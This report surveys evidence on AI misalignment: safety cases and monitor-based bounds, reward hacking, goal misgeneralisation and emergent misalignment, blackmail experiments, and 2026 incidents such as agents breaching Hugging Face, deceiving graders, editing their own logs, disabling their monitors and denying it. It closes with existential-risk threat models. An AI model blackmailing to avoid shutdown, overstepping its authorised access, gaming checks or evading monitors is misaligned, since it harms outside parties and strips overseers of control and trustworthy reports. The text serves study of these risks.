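The rule about test recognition allows for the possibility that a good score means little if the model detects that it is being tested. But the proposal covers only training, not use by employees or customers. OpenAI says that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

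Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is more specific about what a developer has to establish. It concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' means of aligning and controlling it or its successors, and lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. Each has an obvious source of evidence and an obvious weakness:

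| Claim | Possible evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of what training rewarded | Rewards can teach habits that nobody intended |
| Tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest no tendency towards it | Many varied, realistic tests | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring of its everyday work | Monitors may miss an attempt |
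| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Trials in which the right answer is already known | The model's reasoning may become harder to read |

Internal use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests because the work is real. But a clean record shows only that monitors detected no attempts. If monitors catch a share *d* of attempts, *n* uses without an alert give an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the rate of attempts. With monitors that catch half of all attempts, a million clean uses are still consistent with a rate of about six attempts per million uses. If the monitors catch none, the clean record is no evidence about attempts, so any claim based on internal use depends on how well the monitors detect them.

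Outsiders have started to check these claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations to assess its models from the inside. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish its conclusions about all four claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

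OpenAI has also suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well a model can be monitored, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

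For the most serious harms, the required failure rate might be one in a billion or lower. Establishing that by direct testing would take about three billion realistic tests without a failure. Using several safeguards together seems to reduce the testing needed. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only once in a billion times. A developer would then need only about 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure.

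The calculation no longer holds if the safeguards share a weakness. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in all three sets of tests and then defeat all three safeguards in real use. Engineers know how a fire door and a sprinkler work, so they can argue that the two are unlikely to fail together, but developers cannot yet argue this about safeguards that depend on a model's cooperation, its reasoning being readable or another model acting as a monitor.

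## Unexpected behaviour in experiments and in real systems

Developers can write tests only for failures that someone has thought of, so it matters who was surprised by a behaviour and when.

Most bad outputs are ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong year for a battle, and developers know roughly how often these happen. Other behaviour is of a type that researchers had predicted, though nobody expected it in that particular case. Behaviour of a type that nobody foresaw is the rarest and the most worrying, because it shows that the developers' precautions were incomplete. A failure that alignment researchers described years earlier may still surprise engineers running a test if they have never heard of it.

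### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted to reward. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described the best-known early case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

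The boat agent could not have known that people wanted it to finish the race, but language models can often tell what a user wants, as METR showed in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a short program run faster. In one attempt, o3 submitted code that found the answer the scoring software had already calculated. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed extremely fast.

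METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring program. On a broader set, where it usually could not, the figure was 8 of 1,087 (0.7%). When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time, but instructions to solve the problem in the intended way did little to reduce the reward hacking.

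Training can teach a model to cheat even if nobody intends it. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 5% of the time, that cheating works 60% of the time, and that the grader catches a share *d* of the cheats and gives them no reward. If success earns a reward of 1, cheating earns 0.6 × (1 − *d*) on average and honesty earns 0.05, so cheating earns more unless the grader catches more than about 92% of cheats. If the task is impossible, honesty earns nothing, and cheating earns more at any detection rate below 100% unless the developer also penalises the cheats that are caught.

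*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used impossible tasks to measure cheating. The researchers altered the automatic checks on programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version based on real software. On another set of short problems, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty checks cut its cheating from 92% to 1%, but on problems from real software, the same approach cut it only from 66% to 54%.

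### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the scoring rule has no flaw. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent from the first section that ignored a coin. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. It started on the left and earned its reward only by reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. But the coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so getting the coin and running to the far right earned the same score.

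Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant to teach.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much less likely to ignore it. In another game, agents used keys to open chests. Keys were scarce during training, so it helped to pick up every one. In test levels with plenty of keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

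The 2% result is encouraging, but it depended on knowing to vary the coin's position. The developers of a general-purpose agent can't list everything that happened to stay the same throughout its training. The experiments also used small networks playing simple games, so they don't show how often language models make the same mistake. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described this type of failure in theory in 2019.

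### Emergent misalignment

Very few people foresaw emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis or said AI should enslave people.

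The researchers compared this model with several controls, using eight questions and another AI model as the judge:

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | About 0% |
| Flawed code, with no explanation | About 20% |
| Secure code | About 0% |
| Flawed code that the user had requested for a security class | About 0% |

The security-class control is the most informative because its code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for them, so the assistant was not deceiving anyone. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result. A likely explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who would harm a user, and this character carried over to other subjects. OpenAI researchers later found support for this inside a model, where a feature they associated with a "toxic persona" strongly affected the behaviour. They also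 found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the behaviour.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model on examples that contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. This version gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

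Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list of possible results would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising. These ratings are much better evidence that experts had not foreseen the effect than later recollections would be. However, most of the model's answers were still normal, and the rate of abnormal answers fell to about 6% on a broader set of questions. The test also measured only what the model said, not what it would do.

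The researchers had also chosen the bad examples themselves. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary training. The team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that the team knew were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of other bad behaviour got worse at the same time, though nobody had trained it to behave in those ways.

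When the team asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding its real aims. Baseline models that had not learned to cheat showed almost none of this behaviour. Standard safety training then made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but much of the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

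The simplest remedy, though a strange one, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This fits the explanation from the flawed-code experiment, since a model that has permission to cheat would not learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The study shows that ordinary reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour than cheating. The team had deliberately supplied the documents and chosen the vulnerable tasks, so the results don't show that Anthropic's released models had this problem.

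### The blackmail scenarios

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, describes the best-known experiments on harmful behaviour by AI agents. The researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

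When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal, the blackmail stopped. Direct instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail rate to 37% in one test. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

Critics called the scenarios contrived. The emails combined a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on many thrillers may simply continue the story in the obvious way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AISI, compares such work with the studies of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to teach apes language. It argues that research on AI scheming similarly relies too much on striking anecdotes and too readily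 describes models in human terms. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

In the study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the objection that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction, because blackmail should then have been more common when it wrote that it was in a test. But the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so something else could have influenced both what the model wrote about its situation and whether it resorted to blackmail.

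Earlier tests by Apollo Research had a similar weakness. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers, but only after strong instructions to pursue a goal (Fortune, 2026). Such experiments show that models can produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose situations likely to provoke it. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of frequency because nobody designed them.

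### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

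Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

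On 8 July, an agent working on an impossible task concluded that the task's flaw could never lead to the flag, and left a message asking others for ideas. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a grader would check how they obtained the flags, so they spent days trying to deceive it instead of simply submitting them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

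The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. In METR's account, an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasises solutions more, saying that the agents looked to cheat by finding answers online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but METR's is more troubling because knowing how to fool the scorer could help an agent with every task, while a stolen answer helps with only one.

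The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the company's computing infrastructure. They also read data from some users' private datasets. One agent altered private source code, but the change never reached the company's products. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

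### What the agents wrote about the attack

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Others limited what they did. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

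Such restraint was rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none did.

In at least 20% of the transcripts, agents also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to make one command look like another. The stated purpose was nearly always to deceive the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about hiding from people, though they could not rule out having missed more serious cases.

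The strangest finding was that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. A simple drive for a high score can't easily explain this. Some of these agents were running out of computing budget, and some thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but others still had large budgets left.

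Goal misgeneralisation is a better explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised this behaviour to improvised channels. If so, the agents learned to help other agents, but not that they should do so only when a user had set up the collaboration.

The investigation had important limits. It covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except in the cases it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. The broad facts are reliable because the messages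 and OpenAI's own investigation support them, but the percentages given for motives are rough.

### Who should have expected it

To most outsiders, the attack came as a surprise. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. People inside OpenAI had already seen many of the ingredients:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
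| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on a shared system |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the ExploitGym test, and they decide that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads a shared service, and staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it |
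| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages between agents in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The company had seen this type of behaviour weeks before the breach, and researchers had studied reward hacking for a decade. The new element seems to have been the scale of the cooperation. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

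OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for the result, which made similar cheating more likely. Reviews of past training runs found that cheating had increased over the course of training, as had attempts to probe systems outside the task. Yoshua Bengio had suggested a similar cause in a September essay, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). He wrote that when a scoring program misses a cheat, "it pays out anyway, and such cheats become more likely next time".

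### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's explanation focused on how the tests were configured. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise has failed in a different way from one that knows the company is off limits.

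A test at AISI raised the same question. OpenAI says that AISI had authorised agents to attack only a set of simulated networks but had also given them live internet access to download tools. AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, so the limits were at least partly explicit.

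Some incidents did little damage but went unreported for months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it called the episode misalignment and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

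OpenAI then began publishing reports on individual incidents, starting with six in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had listed 19. Most had taken place in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

AI agents also reached government websites, including a Medicare portal. In one case on OpenAI's list, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government statistics site that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. The AI model grading the task was supposed to keep the research honest, but it marked some of the resulting answers correct.

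A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make a payment. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment about three months later. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

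Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision suggests that OpenAI saw the problem as partly a property of its models, since better security around its tests would not have made this one ready for customers.

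Two further incidents took place during ordinary programming work at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages on the company's chat app as permission to do this. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

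The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether they should preserve the monitoring. OpenAI thinks the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job. But persistence doesn't explain the false denial, and the company says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

These lists don't show how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception. It doesn't record how many millions of tasks passed without trouble, or how many incidents nobody noticed. Tests give better estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview tried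 to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Those rates apply to difficult tests of hacking ability, and everyday rates are probably much lower.

### Bad tests or bad behaviour?

Some people see these incidents as mostly an engineering problem, because developers gave capable systems impossible or badly configured tasks, switched off the safeguards and failed to secure the environment. Others see them as misalignment regardless of how good the security was, because the models did things that they could tell were forbidden.

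There is good evidence for the engineering view. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in the same test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

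Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only recently added it. It might have let staff stop the agents much sooner, whatever the agents were trying to do.

Poor security let the agents reach Hugging Face, and impossible tasks are part of why they started looking for another way to pass, but neither explains why agents that had described the attack as out of bounds went ahead with it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the job. Transformer calls the incident a textbook case of misalignment and also compares the models to a student who will do anything to pass an exam. OpenAI itself described the actions as misaligned with the goals of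 the assigned tasks.

Misalignment in this sense doesn't require a secret plan. In an early comment to Fortune, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the incident showed no sign of scheming. METR later found that the agents had worked on ways to falsify their records, which complicates this slightly. But their apparent target was the scorer, and they hid their methods to get a passing grade, the goal OpenAI had given them.

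Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two explanations. If an agent never realised that a system was off limits, as may be true in some of Anthropic's cases, the configuration is the better explanation. If the agent recognised the limit in its reasoning, as many did in July, a clearer boundary would probably not have been enough. It also matters whether the behaviour appears when the task is possible and no test is under way. The two October incidents happened during routine work that the agents could have completed with the monitors left on, so impossible tasks can't account for them.

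The hundredfold reduction is harder to interpret. It shows that the behaviour depends heavily on instructions, which is reassuring for customers. But if agents attacked outside systems in 10% of runs without the protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 1,000 attacks in a million runs. The 10% is only an example, and ExploitGym is far more likely to provoke attacks than most work is. Still, good instructions only suppress a tendency that training created, and people don't always write them.

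Controlled experiments would tell researchers more about what causes this behaviour. They could give the same model possible and impossible versions of a task, with and without a clear statement of the limits, and compare models from before and after the training that OpenAI suspects of contributing to the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI says that it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

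## From the premises to existential risk

None of the 2026 incidents came close to threatening humanity, so anyone who argues from them to extinction has to explain how one could lead to the other. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The three premises belong mostly to the development model. They describe the systems people are likely to have and how little people will understand them, but not what those systems would do or why nobody would stop them.

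### The argument in steps

A complete version of the argument has seven steps:

1. Rapid gains: AI capabilities rise fast.
2. Opacity: nobody can yet adequately explain large models' outputs.
3. Serious harm: scaling will yield systems capable of it.
4. Systematic conduct: harmful actions involving these systems will push in a consistent direction, unlike scattered mistakes.
5. Reach: the systems will have enough access and resources to affect humanity as a whole.
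6. Failed correction: people will not stop or repair the harm in time.
7. Permanence: humanity will die out or never regain its influence over its future.

If all seven hold, an existential catastrophe follows. The three premises alone aren't enough to guarantee it. Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than last year's, that nobody can explain and that could design a deadly pathogen. The model never tries to design one, the company never connects it to a laboratory, and staff delete it after a year. All three premises are true in this example, but nobody dies.

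Each of the four added claims can also be false while the others are true. A system whose errors follow no pattern causes scattered damage, as faulty software does now. A hostile system on one disconnected computer lacks reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a shared project and some reach, but people found out and the damage was limited. People failed to stop the Black Death for years, but Europe recovered.

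Because the conclusion concerns a risk, its defenders have to show only that all four added claims could plausibly hold together, not prove them. If each claim has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8%. At 70% each, it is 24%. Two people who agree on every premise can therefore give the conclusion probabilities that differ by a factor of about 30.

### Four threat models

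Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divide the severe risks of artificial general intelligence into misalignment, misuse, mistakes and structural risks. The four threat models in the table correspond roughly to these, and they depend on different steps:

| Claim | Takeover by misaligned systems | Deliberate misuse | Accidents with highly capable agents | Gradual loss of human influence |
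|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains | Not essential, but leave less time to react | Not essential, but safeguards may lag | Not essential, but make past experience a poor guide | Not needed |
| Opacity | Needed in practice, since developers could otherwise find the harmful aim | Not needed | Helps to hide faults | Not needed |
| Serious harm | Needed | Needed | Needed | Systems need only replace people at work |
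| Systematic conduct | Comes from the system's goals | Comes from the user's intentions | Not needed if one failure is large enough | Comes from competition |
| Reach | The system gains it | The user provides or gains it | People grant it | People grant it, one job at a time |
| Failed correction | The system resists | The attack outruns the response | The failure spreads too fast | Nobody can afford to opt out |
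| Permanence | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Misuse would remain a risk even if scientists completely understood AI models, because a malicious user could get just as much help from them. Kenton and colleagues propose to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers, through security, access restrictions and monitoring. Better understanding of the models might improve these defences.

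Accidents are the hardest of the four to turn into an existential catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts ordinary technological failures with agents that actively work against people. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively work to spread. To cause an existential catastrophe, an accident involving no such agent would have to do almost all its damage at once. It is more plausible as what Ord calls an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* explains this as something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being one itself. An example would be an AI agent shutting down power grids by mistake during a military crisis.

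In a 2022 literature review, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind sorted threat models in which the main source of danger is technical, using the cause of the misalignment and the path to catastrophe. The cause can be specification gaming, where training rewards the wrong behaviour (as with the boat in the lagoon), or goal misgeneralisation (as with the agent that ignored the coin). Catastrophe can come either from a misaligned system that seeks power or from interactions between many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop.

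Most threat models in the review, including Carlsmith's, combined both causes with power-seeking. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objects that the classification describes the technical causes too coarsely. The Hugging Face attack gives this objection some support because it had both causes. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to rewarded cheating and partly to a habit of collaboration that spread to the wrong setting.

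### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires neither a jump in capabilities nor any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human work. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken in several stages:

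1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend and less to bargain with. They also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take.
3. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
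4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to care what their citizens want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to their own. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Making each AI system obey its designers would not prevent either outcome, because the designers may be competing for profit or power.

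*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. That makes correction harder, since the danger may never become obvious at any one moment. But a slow process also gives people many chances to change course.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could lead to unrest, falling demand or a political ban, and any of these might slow AI development before the loss of influence became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each institution's decline makes the others harder to use, so voters might have lost their leverage by the time they wanted to use it.

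Norway stayed democratic after oil made its government much less dependent on ordinary taxes, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needed its people to work, so its history is only a partial guide. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues identified is plausible but largely untested, because labour's share of income has long been stable.

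### Instrumental convergence

A takeover requires systematic harmful conduct. The usual reason to expect such conduct is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Carlsmith quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the claim is true, systems with quite different mistaken goals would all tend to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, even if nobody built them to hate people.

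The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument that AI systems would take over depends on the last claim, which doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender of the argument has to show that AI systems would lack such restraints or give them too little weight.

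Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined an agent's power in a situation, or state, *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that state onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the different rewards the agent might care about, so power here means the ability to get whatever one happens to want.

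Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single random number. An agent that can move to any of four states and stay there has a power of 0.8, the average of the best of four random numbers. If the agent must choose between shutting down and those four states, shutdown has the highest reward in only one case out of five. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards.

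Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that we can learn much from it about real systems. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With 96 dream states and four others, the best state is in Dreamland 96% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. So either the danger has an easy fix or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

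Thorstad's deeper objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random. He could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of terrible options doesn't make him likely to choose one. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

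These objections refute the attempt to derive a takeover from counting alone. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to adopt disastrous goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model that understands morality well enough to give such an answer may still not act on it. OpenAI's o3 cheated, yet every time METR asked, it answered that its cheating went against users' intentions. Agents in the July 2026 attack wrote that their actions were out of bounds, then continued.

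Those agents sought access, credentials and control of servers as means to an end, which is some evidence for instrumental convergence. However, their goal was to pass a test, and nothing they did suggests that they would have disempowered humanity to pass it. The evidence that agents would seek some unauthorised power is much stronger than the evidence that they would seek a catastrophic amount.

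Belief that AI poses an existential risk still depends heavily on theory. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, whose main threat model is misaligned power-seeking, put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she said her view rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the evidence for extreme power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive", and the later incidents add to the concern without settling the question.

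### Whether opacity is evidence of hidden aims

El Louadi (2025) rightly points out in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that a model can be impossible to interpret without having any agency or strategic awareness. Opacity is therefore not evidence of harmful aims. A careful version of the argument takes that evidence from models' behaviour, and uses opacity to explain why developers can't rule out harmful aims when a model behaves well.

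El Louadi also wrote, in November 2025, that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness, sustained self-improvement or intractable lethal misalignment. The claim about strategic awareness is now harder to defend, since agents in 2026 inferred how a grader might check their work and spent days trying to deceive it. The other two claims still hold. AI now speeds up AI research, but people are still involved in the process, and no misaligned system has proved both lethal and impossible to correct.

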